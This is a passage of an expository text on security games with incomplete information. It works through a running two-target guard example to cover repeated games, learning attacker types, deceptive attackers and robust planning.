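which is 1/4 at *p* = 1/2. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value per round of a very long game is cav *u*(*p*), where cav *u* is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. A function is concave if no straight line joining two points of its graph rises above the graph. The function *p*(1 − *p*) is already concave, so cav *u* equals *u* and the spy can do no better in the long run than 1/4.

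Renault (2018), in his survey *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out the proof in two halves. The first shows what the informed player can secure. By letting his first move depend partly on what he knows, he can move the guard's belief from *p* to any set of beliefs that average to *p*. If he reveals nothing more after that, he gets the average of *u* over those beliefs. If the spy moved her belief to 3/4 or 1/4 with equal chance, he would get 3/16 a night, which is less than 1/4, so here he should reveal nothing. Where *u* is not concave, he gains by revealing something, and the best choice gives him exactly cav *u*.

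The other half shows that the spy cannot get more. Since the guard's beliefs are a martingale between 0 and 1, they can't keep changing by large amounts. Over *T* nights, starting at 1/2, the average nightly change in her probability is at most 1/(2√*T*), which is 0.05 for 100 nights. So on most nights the spy behaves almost the same whatever he knows, and he can get little more than *u* at her current belief.

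Renault's survey includes a game in which both extremes fail. The two possible payoff matrices for the informed player are:

```
State a:   4   0   2        State b:   0   4  −2
           4   0  −2                   0   4   2
```

If the informed player reveals the state, the opponent can hold him to 0 by picking the middle column in state a and the left column in state b. If he hides it, the opponent can pick the right-hand column, which averages 0. He does better by choosing one row and playing it every round, taking the top row with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b, and the bottom row otherwise. Seeing the top row raises the opponent's probability of state a to 3/4. The average payoffs in that row are then 3, 1 and 1, so the informed player gets at least 1 a round. *Using or Hiding Private Information* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) describes a third kind of game, in which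 full disclosure is best and earns 4 a round in the long run, against 2.5 for hiding. Aumann's *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, reprinted in 2025, has a section on each of the three cases.

In a short game, the informed player can wait until the end to use his private information. The spy can toss a coin to decide where to go on every night but the last, then go where he wants on the last night. This guarantees him an average of (*n* + 1)/(4*n*) over *n* nights, or 0.3 over five.

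Jacquemet and Koessler tested the theory on people in a laboratory, with games of one to five rounds that included the spy's matrices multiplied by ten. The informed players' average payoffs fell as the games grew longer and stayed between the theoretical values for a single round and for an endless game. These players used their information well when using it was to their advantage, but they could not hide it completely when they would have gained by doing so. A guard facing a human spy may therefore learn more than the theory predicts.

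The defender cannot update her beliefs without assuming a strategy for the spy, and he may bluff by using a different one. Aumann and Maschler gave her a strategy that needs no such assumption, using a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell. In the spy game, she keeps two running averages, one of what she would have lost so far if he wanted A and one of what she would have lost if he wanted B. If only one average is above 1/4, she guards the corresponding room. If both are, she guards each room with a probability proportional to how far its average is above 1/4. In the long run, this keeps both averages at or below 1/4, whatever he does.

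Later researchers changed the theorem's assumptions. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces the guard with a succession of guards who each care only about their own shift. The theorem still holds if they see all past actions, but if they see them imperfectly, the informed player may do better than against one permanent guard. Renault studied a spy whose aim changes over time by a known random process, and found a long-run value much like Aumann and Maschler's. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) shows that under other ways of adding up payoffs over time, the informed player can still guarantee cav *u*, but the opponent may be unable to keep him from getting more. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) restates the known result that an endless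 game may have no value if both sides have secrets.

Most security games are not zero-sum and have a finite number of rounds. Nguyen and colleagues solved games of two or three rounds in which Nature draws the attacker's type once and both sides choose simultaneously in each round, averaging results over 220 games with random payoffs for each setting. They counted an attacker as lying when he attacked a target that was not his best choice for that round. With two types, attackers lied most when the prior was not close to 0 or 1, since a nearly certain defender is hard to mislead. Attackers also lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had almost enough guards to cover every target.

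Nguyen and colleagues then compared three pairs of players. When the defender updated her beliefs as if the attacker were honest, but he was lying, he gained a great deal and she lost a great deal. Most of that gain and loss disappeared when she allowed for lying. The games were small, and the method took more than 24 minutes for a game with three rounds and five targets.

### A new attacker every night

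When Nature draws a new attacker each time, he has no later round to prepare for, so he attacks the target that is best for him. The defender has to estimate how common each type is while she protects the targets, and any plan she tries in order to learn may lower her payoff.

The usual measure of that cost is regret. Let *U*(*x*) be her expected payoff from plan *x* against the true mix of types, *x*\* the best plan, and *x*ₜ the plan she uses on night *t*. Her regret over *T* nights is

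Reg(*T*) = the sum, over *t* from 1 to *T*, of *U*(*x*\*) − *U*(*x*ₜ).

Researchers look for methods whose regret grows more slowly than *T*, because the average loss per night from not knowing the mix then shrinks towards zero.

In the two-target game, the defender's best plan is to guard A with probability 2/3 if type 1 attackers are more common and 1/3 if type 2 attackers are. If three in four attackers are type 1, the wrong plan raises her expected loss from 1.25 to 1.75 a night, a regret of 0.5. She is unlikely to make that mistake for long, because the chance that type 1 is in the minority among her first 20 intruders is below 1 per cent.

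If the share of type 1 is 0.51, she may need thousands of intruders to find out which type is more common, but she loses only 0.02 a night by choosing wrongly. The worst case for a period of *T* nights is a share about 1/√*T* away from one-half. She cannot reliably tell which type is more common in that time, and the wrong choice loses her about 2/√*T* a night, so her total loss is proportional to √*T*. No method can avoid regret of this order. Ignoring constant factors, it comes to about 100 units over 10,000 nights, or 0.01 a night.

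How close a defender can get to this limit depends on what she sees afterwards. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, assume that she knows each type's payoffs but not how common the types are. They distinguish type feedback, in which she learns each attacker's type after the attack, from action feedback, in which she sees only what he did. For one attacker a night, with *K* types and *L* actions for the defender, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove:

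| What the defender sees | Regret their methods guarantee | Regret no method can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| His type | √(min(*L*, *K*) × *T*) | √(min(*L*, *K*) × *T*) |
| Only his action | at most *K*√*T* | √(min(*L*, *K*) × *T*) |

With type feedback, the defender can simply play the plan each night that would have done best against the attackers seen so far. Several attackers may come on the same night, and ten attackers with five possible types each give almost ten million combinations. She could never estimate how common each combination is, but she only needs to estimate how well each plan would do. A few observations are enough for that, and her regret grows only very slowly with the number of attackers. This result relies on each attacker's payoffs not depending on what the other attackers do.

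With action feedback, what the defender learns depends on her plan. If she guards A more than two-thirds of the time, both types attack B and she learns nothing about how common each type is. If she guards A between one-third and two-thirds of the time, the attacker's target reveals his type. When type 1 is the majority, her best plan lies exactly on the edge of this informative range, where her payoff jumps. Such jumps are one of the main difficulties in the subject.

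Personnat and colleagues divide all possible plans into regions within which every type's best reply stays the same, like the three ranges in the two-target game. Inside a region the defender's payoff changes smoothly, and she can use what she sees under one plan to estimate her payoff from any other plan there. One of their methods treats the regions like slot machines. It estimates the best payoff in each region from the records, adds a bonus that shrinks as she tries the region more often, and picks the region with the highest total. The bonus makes her return to neglected regions until she has good reason to drop them.

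Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, drop the assumption that the defender knows the types' payoffs. They prove that learning from action feedback can then take impractically long in the worst case. If each payoff takes *L* bits to write down, there are games in which any method has regret of the order of 2²ᴸ over a comparable number of rounds. For 32-bit payoffs, 2²ᴸ is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

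In the games that prove this, the defender gets a positive payoff only if her plan falls in one tiny region, where every type takes the one action that is good for her. Everywhere else she sees the same mix of actions, since one type's change of action can offset another's, so she has to try the regions one by one.

Learning the attackers' types removes the difficulty because the defender can then study each type separately. Suppose she doesn't know how often she must guard A in the two-target game before type 1 switches from A to B. If she guards A half the time and a type 1 attacker goes to A, the switching point is above 1/2. If another goes to B when she guards A three-quarters of the time, it is below 3/4. Each type 1 attacker lets her halve the remaining interval, so ten are enough to locate the point to within about 0.001.

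Bollini and colleagues' method works in stages, halving the margin of error after each one. In each stage, the defender estimates how common the types are, ignores those rarer than the margin, finds the regions for the rest, and drops every plan that falls short of the best by more than a multiple of the margin. The regret grows roughly as √*T* when the number of the defender's actions is fixed, but it can grow exponentially with that number. Other researchers have shown that this exponential growth is unavoidable even with a single type.

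A real defender usually gets something between the two kinds of feedback. She sees which target was attacked, and may learn the attacker's type if she catches him. These models also assume that each attacker sees her plan for that night. A real attacker learns her plan by watching for weeks, so if she changes it every night to experiment, he sees only an average of her plans. The bounds fit a defender who rarely changes her plan and announces it, or an online platform whose users can look up the current rules.

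### Attackers who imitate another type

The methods for learning an attacker's payoffs assume that he responds honestly. An attacker who will still be there after the learning ends can imitate another type throughout. The defender then computes the best plan against payoffs the attacker does not have.

Suppose the same attacker stays in the two-target game and the defender can learn any switching point. If a type 1 attacker plays honestly, she guards A with probability 2/3, and each night he gains 1/3 and she loses 1. He can instead imitate an attacker who values the two targets equally and so switches at 1/2. She then guards A half the time. An attacker with equal values would be indifferent between the targets at that point, so type 1 can attack A and still be consistent with the pretence. He gains 3 × 1/2 − 1/2 = 1 a night, and her loss rises to 1.5.

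He would like her to guard A even less, but he can't get her to do that and still attack A. If he pretends to switch at 0.4, she guards A with probability 0.4 and expects him to attack B, which she guards more often. To keep up the pretence he has to attack B, and he loses 0.2 on average. A type 2 attacker faces the mirror image of this problem, so he also pretends to switch at 1/2, and attacks B.

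Guarding each target half the time is the defender's maximin strategy, which minimizes her worst possible loss. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, prove that in security games with one attacker, leading the defender to play a maximin strategy is always one of the attacker's best deceptions. If that strategy gives every target partial protection, every best deception leads to it. The attacker can do this by acting as if the game were zero-sum.

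The defender could have found her maximin strategy without learning anything about the attacker. In the two-target game, learning leaves her worse off, because the plan she learns loses 1.5 a night, while the best plan based on the prior alone loses 1.25.

The harm depends on which types the defender considers possible. If she knows that only types 1 and 2 exist, neither gains by consistently imitating the other. A type 1 attacker posing as type 2 would have to attack B while she guarded it two-thirds of the time, and would lose 1/3 on average. If she also considers possible a type who values both targets equally, types 1 and 2 can both gain by imitating that type.

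Experiments by Gan, Guo and colleagues show the same pattern. They generated games with 100 attacker types, mostly with 50 targets and ten guards. For each type, they measured the share the defender kept of the payoff she would have got if the attacker had been honest, and then took the lowest share. A defender who ignored deception lost very little when the types were random, but a great deal when the list always included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposite to hers.

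Gan, Guo and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a policy, a rule fixed in advance for how she will respond to each type she seems to be facing. The attacker knows the rule and uses it to choose which type to imitate. For security games with a finite list of types, they give a fast method for finding the policy that keeps the largest share of her payoff in the worst case. Under this policy, no attacker gains by pretending. In their experiments, it sometimes recovered nearly all the payoff she would have lost to deception.

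For long or unknown lists they propose a simpler rule. Whenever the attacker's apparent type is indifferent between several targets, the defender nudges him towards one of them at random, favouring those that are better for her. An honest attacker loses nothing, since the targets are equally good for him, but an impostor may have to attack a target he does not want.

The two-target game shows how such a policy works. Suppose the list contains types 1 and 2 and a third type who values both targets equally. If the attacker behaves like the third type, the defender guards A either slightly more or slightly less than half the time, with equal chance, so that he attacks B or A respectively. Type 1 then expects 0.5 from imitating the third type, instead of 1. This is still more than the 1/3 he gets from honesty, so she also guards A with probability just below 0.625, instead of 2/3, against anyone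 who behaves like type 1. Honesty now gives him slightly more than 0.5, and she loses about 1.125. If she treats type 2 symmetrically, she does better than by ignoring the evidence, and much better than by assuming that it reveals the attacker's true type.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with poachers. A ranger patrols one of two areas, and the poacher is equally likely to be type A, who values the first area much more, or type B, who values both equally. If both types were honest, she would patrol the first area three-quarters of the time against type A and half the time against type B, for an average payoff of 0.25. But type A does better by imitating type B, and her payoff then falls to 0. Suppose she instead patrols the first area slightly more than half the time whenever she seems to face type B. An honest type B then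 goes to the second area, which barely lowers her payoff. To keep up the imitation, type A would have to go there too, where he expects to lose, so he stops pretending. Her average payoff rises to 0.2475, compared with 0 from the best single plan for both types.

Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that in general Stackelberg games, even a good approximation to the best policy is NP-hard to find. They also point out that the follower's deception does not always hurt the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, the leader commits to cooperating, and both end up better off than if each had betrayed the other.

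Both studies assume that an impostor never drops the pretence. A policy that makes consistent imitation unprofitable may not stop an attacker who does drop it, as the type 1 attacker did by going to B on the first of two nights and A on the second. Suppose that under the policy above he imitates type 2 until the defender guards A with probability 0.375, and then attacks A once. He gets 3 × 0.625 − 0.375 = 1.5 from that attack, three times what he gets from a night of honest play, although she then learns that he was lying.

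## Testing the model against wrong probabilities and missing types

A defender who has solved her game has a plan that depends on four sets of guesses: the list of types, their payoffs, their probabilities, and the assumption that every attacker picks his best target. She can test the plan before she relies on it, by changing one guess at a time and recalculating her loss:

1. Change the prior until the best plan changes, and compare that turning point with the range of priors that the evidence allows.
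2. Calculate what the plan would lose if the true prior lay beyond the turning point.
3. Change each attacker's payoffs slightly and see whether any type switches targets.
4. Add types that are not on the list, and find how common each would have to be before another plan did better.
5. Let some attackers choose badly.
6. Compare the results with those of a plan that uses no probabilities at all.

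### Running the checks on the two-target game

In the commitment version of the game, let *x* again be the probability that the defender guards A, and let *p* be the true share of type 1 attackers. When *x* is between 1/3 and 2/3, so that the two types go to different targets, she loses

3*p*(1 − *x*) + 3(1 − *p*)*x*

on average. This falls as *x* rises if *p* is above 1/2 and grows if *p* is below it, so her best plan jumps from 1/3 to 2/3 as *p* passes 1/2 and does not change anywhere else. The table gives her average loss:

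| True share of type 1 | Guards A with probability 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

A defender who believes the share is 0.75 when it is really 0.25 loses 1.75 a night, when she could have lost only 1.25. If she guards each target half the time, she loses 1.5 whatever the share is. Compared with the even split, acting on a prior of 0.75 lowers her loss by 0.25 a night if the prior is right and raises it by 0.25 if the true share is 0.25.

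The log of 40 intruders passes the first check because its range for the true share, roughly 0.6 to 0.85, is entirely above 1/2. The log of eight intruders gives the same estimate of 0.75 but fails because the true share could be below 1/2.

For the third check, suppose success at A is worth 2.9 to a type 1 attacker instead of 3. He then switches to B at *x* = 3.9/5.9 (about 0.661), just below 2/3, so every attacker goes to B and her loss rises from 1.25 to 2. An error of about 3 per cent in one payoff raises her loss more than mistaking a share of 0.25 for 0.75 does. Guarding A with probability 0.6, which protected her at little extra loss against attackers who miscounted her nights, also works here, because type 1 then keeps attacking A as long as success there is worth at least 2 to him.

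The fourth check adds an attacker who values both targets equally and so attacks whichever she guards less. If she guards A with probability 2/3, he attacks B and she loses 2 on average. With an even split she loses 1.5 on average to him, as she does to every other type. Suppose he makes up a share *e* of attackers and three-quarters of the rest are type 1. She then loses an average of 1.25(1 − *e*) + 2*e* by guarding A with probability 2/3. This is less than 1.5 until *e* reaches 1/3, when type 1 makes up half of all attackers.

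That threshold depends on how much damage the missing type does. If he is an arsonist who would do 9 in damage, her expected loss against him is 6 under the plan and 4.5 under the even split, and the even split does better overall once he makes up one in seven attackers. If he would do 300 in damage, the even split does better once he makes up one in 200.

Omitting some other types makes the forecast loss wrong but does not change the best plan. An attacker with an informant in the building always goes to the unguarded target, so she loses 3 to him wherever she stands. If one attacker in ten has an informant, her expected loss is 1.425 instead of 1.25. No other way of dividing her nights would reduce it, but vetting the staff would. Attackers who pick a target by tossing a coin do not change the best plan either, because she loses an average of 1.5 to them at any value of *x*.

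These checks are needed even when the model has predicted well. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, recount an earlier finding that a method for learning opponents' types can predict their actions correctly without ever learning how common the types are. The same happens to a defender who guards A four nights in five. She expects every attack to fall on B, and every attack does, so her correct predictions don't show her how common each type is.

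### When players may not be rational

Coin-tossing attackers are harmless in the two-target game, but they can cause problems in a model that uses Harsanyi's device of treating an action that a player lacks as available with a very low payoff. The device works if the player is rational. *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation* (Hu and Stuart, 2002) shows that conclusions that hold in the original game may not hold after the transformation if there is no common belief of rationality. Common belief of rationality means that everyone believes the players are rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on.

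This can mislead a defender. Suppose the only attacker cannot reach A, where she would lose 60 in a fire. She should guard B every night, since she would then lose nothing. In the transformed game, "attack A" stays on his list with a payoff of −2. Now suppose she thinks there is a 0.1 probability that he picks at random from his list. The model then includes a 0.05 probability of an attack on A, so her expected loss appears to be 60 × 0.05 = 3 if she guards B every night and 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 if she guards A. She moves to A, and the real attacker, who can only go to B, succeeds every time.

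The attacker's doubts about the defender's rationality can do similar damage. Suppose she has no key to A, and the modeller records this as a very low payoff for guarding it. An attacker who thinks she might act irrationally will expect her to guard A on some nights, so he may avoid a target she cannot protect.

Hu and Stuart show that the original conclusions still hold in a model that Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger published in 1995, in which a type specifies what its player does as well as what he wants and believes. As a simpler precaution, a defender who is sure that a type lacks an action can leave that action off the type's list. The program DOBSS makes this easy because it gives every type its own block of constraints.

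### Planning for the worst case

A defender who does not trust her probabilities can do without them. In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) ask her only for the lowest and highest values each attacker payoff could have. They argue that experts find this easier than specifying a probability distribution.

For any plan, the defender works out the minimum and maximum that an attack on each target could be worth to the attacker. He can be sure of getting the highest of the minimum values, so he might attack any target whose maximum is at least that high and will ignore the rest. The defender picks the plan that minimizes her worst loss over the targets he might attack. These include targets that tie, so she doesn't rely on the usual convention that an indifferent attacker chooses the target that suits her best. Kiekintveld and colleagues consider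 that convention unintuitive when the players are enemies.

Suppose that in the two-target game the defender knows only that success at either target is worth between 1 and 3 to the attacker, a range that covers both types. If she guards A with probability 2/3, an attacker might still find B worth attacking, and she would lose 2 on average. To guarantee an average loss of no more than 1.4, she would have to guard each target with probability at least 0.533 or make it unattractive to every possible attacker. Guarding both that often would take more than one guard, and making A unattractive would leave B too exposed. The lowest average loss she can guarantee is 1.5, by guarding each target half the time.

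The algorithm repeats this kind of test at different levels of loss. Each time, it calculates the least guarding that would guarantee that level and compares it with the number of guards available. If there are enough guards, it tries a lower loss, and otherwise a higher one, halving the range of possible losses with each test. Doubling the number of targets makes each test take about four times as long, a modest increase compared with the growth in solving time for Bayesian games with many types. In experiments by Kiekintveld and colleagues, the method was faster than earlier ones and found better plans, even in games where the payoffs did follow a probability distribution.

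Narrow intervals can give a plan as good as a Bayesian one. In the earlier example where all attackers resemble type 1 but value success at A at anywhere from 2 to 4, the interval method has the defender guard A with probability just below 0.6. This guarantees a loss of at most about 1.2, which matches the best plan found with the full distribution. If a cautious expert widens the interval to 1 to 4, the defender splits coverage evenly and the guaranteed limit on the loss rises to 1.5. The defender no longer has to state a probability, but the plan now depends on the ends of the interval as much as it did on the prior.

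She can also apply the worst-case rule to the mix of types. If she trusts the list of types and the payoffs, and knows only that the share of type 1 is between 0.6 and 0.85, she loses at most 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 by guarding A with probability 2/3, which is better than an even split. If the share could be as low as 0.4, she could lose 1.6 with that plan, and the even split has the smaller worst case.

A defender who follows Harsanyi's Bayesian hypothesis would instead average over the possible shares and act on the result. But many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds in a way that no single set of probabilities can explain, a pattern called the Ellsberg paradox. Epstein and Wang (1996) show in *“Beliefs about Beliefs” without Probabilities* that types do not require the Bayesian hypothesis. They replace the layers of beliefs about beliefs with layers of preferences, which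 allows the model to include players who are wary of unknown odds.

### Robust games

In the interval model, only the defender is unsure of a payoff. Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed a model in 2006 where any player may be unsure of payoffs. Players assign no probabilities to them and instead consider the worst payoffs within a known range. In equilibrium, no player can improve his worst case if only he changes strategy.

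Suppose both sides choose at once and the attacker is certain to be type 1. Neither side knows whether the defender's loss at A would be 5 or 1, because the store there may be full or nearly empty. In a robust game, the defender plans as if the loss were always 5, rather than the average of 3. She will randomise only if the attacker goes to A with probability 3/8, since 5 × 3/8 = 3 × 5/8. He is still indifferent when she guards A with probability 2/3.

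In *Robust games*, Radi (2017) extends the model to a broader class of payoff functions. He finds that its equilibria are approximate Nash equilibria of the same game without uncertainty, meaning no player could gain more than some amount ε by switching strategies. In *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, Crespi (2020) identifies ε as the extra profit a player would make by reducing his uncertainty.

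In the example, suppose the defender learns that the loss at A is exactly 3 while the attacker carries on as before. Her robust strategy loses 1.625, but she could guard B every night and lose only 1.125. The difference of 0.5 is ε, an upper limit on what it is worth paying someone to look inside the store, provided the attacker does not find out.

Caution on both sides can change the outcome. Radi applies the theory to two firms that choose how much to produce, and finds that the results differ significantly from those in the same market without uncertainty.

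### Trusting the prior halfway

Li and colleagues study a compromise between using the probabilities and ignoring them. They measure a strategy by its missed opportunity, which is how far it falls short of the best possible payoff when the probabilities are correct, and its risk, which is how far it can fall short when they are wrong.

Li and colleagues' simplest example is matching pennies. Player 1 gains 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and he has a forecast of how often his opponent plays heads. If he always follows the forecast, he misses nothing when it is right. When it is completely wrong, he loses 1 where he could have gained 1, so he risks 2. If he ignores the forecast and tosses his coin, he misses 1 and risks 1. If he follows the forecast with probability λ and tosses the coin otherwise, he misses 1 − λ and risks 1 + λ. Li and colleagues prove that anyone who misses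 at most 1 − λ must risk at least 1 + λ, so no strategy can do better.

The same trade-off appears in the two-target game if the share of type 1 could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Full trust in the estimate misses nothing and risks 0.5. An even split misses 0.25 and risks 0.25. A defender who gives each approach equal weight guards A with probability 7/12, misses 0.125 and risks 0.375. The table shows her loss when she believes that the share is 0.75:

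| Guards A with probability | She is right | True share is 0.25 | She is right, but type 1 switches to B at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (full trust) | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 7/12 (half trust) | 1.375 | 1.625 | 1.375 |
| 1/2 (no trust) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Half trust also moves the plan away from the point where type 1 switches, an advantage that cannot appear in matching pennies.

Li and colleagues treat a type as a fixed way of behaving that does not react to the player's strategy, whereas a type in a Bayesian Stackelberg game observes the plan and responds. They extend their result to games with many stages, where their limits on what is achievable are accurate only up to constant factors. They also use records of real elephant movements to simulate a ranger protecting elephants from six types of poacher, and compare her average payoff at different levels of trust in her estimate. The theory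 shows what the defender gives up at each level of trust, but she still has to choose a level by judging how likely her estimate is to be wrong.

### Forecasting the attacker

Adversarial risk analysis uses probabilities but does not assume equilibrium or a common prior. It supports one player, usually the defender, who forecasts the opponent's choice as an uncertain event, much as Kadane and Larkey recommended. Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2025), in *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games*, adopt this approach because opponents in defence and homeland security hide information and spread disinformation, so neither side is likely to know the other's beliefs.

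The defender forecasts the attack by simulating the attacker's decision. She does not know his payoffs or his beliefs about where she will be, so she draws both at random from distributions that describe her uncertainty, works out his best attack, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which he picks a target is her probability that he will attack it. She then chooses the defence with the highest expected payoff.

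In the two-target game, suppose the attacker cannot watch the defender, and she has no idea how often he expects her to guard A. She therefore treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Type 1 attacks A if he expects her there less than two-thirds of the time, so she gives him a 2/3 chance of attacking A. The chance for type 2 is 1/3. With a prior of 0.75 on type 1, her forecast probability of an attack on A is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 7/12. She should therefore guard A every night, with an expected loss of 3 × 5/12 = 1.25, compared with 1.5 in the equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

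The saving depends on the attacker not following the same reasoning. Camacho and colleagues make the defender a "level-2" thinker, who imagines an attacker that does not treat her as a strategic player. An attacker who works out that she is always at A will go to B, and she will lose 3 each time. She could imagine a more sophisticated attacker, but she would then have to describe his beliefs about her beliefs about him, which is the regress that Harsanyi set out to avoid. Camacho and colleagues say their method extends to higher levels, but the defender has to supply the extra beliefs.

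The calculation is also slow when there are many possible defences and attacks, because it alternates between simulating one player's problem and solving the other's. Camacho and colleagues speed it up with augmented probability simulation. A program draws defences, attacks and outcomes at random so that each defence comes up in proportion to its expected payoff. The defence that comes up most often is the best one. If the defender scores 1 for stopping an attack and 0 otherwise, the program draws guarding A 7/12 of the time and guarding B 5/12 of the time. The method doesn't help with only two defences, but it lets the program search a continuous range without calculating the expected payoff of every defence in it. They apply it to problems with several stages and illustrate it with a case of disinformation warfare.

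### Players with different pictures of the game

All the methods so far give the defender a single picture of the game, even if that picture is uncertain. In a hypergame, the players have different pictures of the game. No player realises this in a first-level hypergame, while at least one does in a second-level hypergame.

Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* uses his theory to analyse how to exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs. The table of contents printed with Part I describes this analysis as a numerical example.

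In the simultaneous version of the two-target game, if the attackers believe the prior is 0.6 when it is 0.75, a defender who notices their mistake can cut her loss from 1.375 to 1.125 by guarding A every night.

She has to be right about what the attackers believe. If they think that 90 per cent of them are type 1, only about 42 per cent of attacks fall on A. She then loses 1.75 by guarding A every night, compared with 1.58 by playing her equilibrium strategy. Exploiting the attackers' mistake may also reveal it to them. Attackers who expect her at A two nights in three would think there was less than a 2 per cent chance of finding her there ten nights running. If they conclude that they have misunderstood the game and one of them goes to B, her loss that night cancels more than six nights' gain.

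*Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) looks for plans that do not arouse this kind of suspicion. Moving target defence protects a computer system by changing its configuration so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. In the paper's model, the attacker knows only a probability distribution over the possible configurations, while the defender knows both the true configuration and the attacker's distribution. This makes the game a second-level hypergame. The paper defines a hyper Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply given his own beliefs about the game, and neither player sees anything that would make him doubt those beliefs.

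The proof that such an equilibrium exists uses the Harsanyi transformation, with a virtual player called nature that draws the attacker's type. The transformation still works here even though the model doesn't assume that the players all see the game the same way.

Zhang and colleagues then ask when the defender's best commitment is also stable in this sense. They build a set of linear equations from the payoffs and the probabilities. If the equations have a solution, the commitment is stable, as it always is with a single type. This result is best read as being about the defender's plan, because the attacker's replies may have to change. In the two-target game, for example, type 1's replies change even though the defender's plan is the same whether or not she commits first.

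They also consider a defender whose estimate of the attacker's distribution is slightly wrong, perhaps because an enemy has tampered with her data. If the estimate is close enough to the truth, her equilibrium plan remains good. In the two-target game, if the true share is above 1/2, any estimate above 1/2 leads to the same plan as the true share would.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) presents a more general tool for such situations. It extends multi-agent influence diagrams, which represent a game as a network of decisions, chance events and payoffs, so that players can disagree about which game they are playing and about what the others believe. The modeller then has to specify all these beliefs, including the beliefs about other players' beliefs that Harsanyi's single distribution supplied automatically.

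### When to keep Nature's probabilities

A defender should keep the prior if her plan stays the same across the range of priors consistent with the evidence, as it does with the log of 40 intruders. Collecting more data to refine 0.75 to 0.78 would then be wasted effort. She also has good reason to keep it if she commits to a plan that attackers can observe, because they then do not need to share her prior, and the philosophical dispute over common priors does not affect her choice.

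The defender should give the prior less weight, or drop it, when her best plan changes within the plausible range of probabilities and the wrong plan would lead to large losses. This is likely when an attack has never happened before, when a small share of unlisted attackers could do enormous damage, or when attackers may have shaped the record to deceive her. Half trust in the prior suits a defender who has some evidence but would find the full loss from an error hard to bear. An interval or worst-case plan suits a defender who can say what attackers might want but not how many want it.

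Whichever she chooses, she should keep her plan slightly away from any point where a common type would switch to a target she seldom guards. In the two-target game, she loses 0.1 a night by doing this but is protected against a jump of 0.75.

Adversarial risk analysis is better suited to attackers who cannot watch the defender and are unlikely to reason several steps ahead. She should not use it to justify standing at the same post every night if attackers can find out where she stands. Exploiting a false belief requires the most information, because she must know what the attackers believe and notice when they stop believing it. Without a source for this, she is safer with a plan that would still work if their beliefs were correct.
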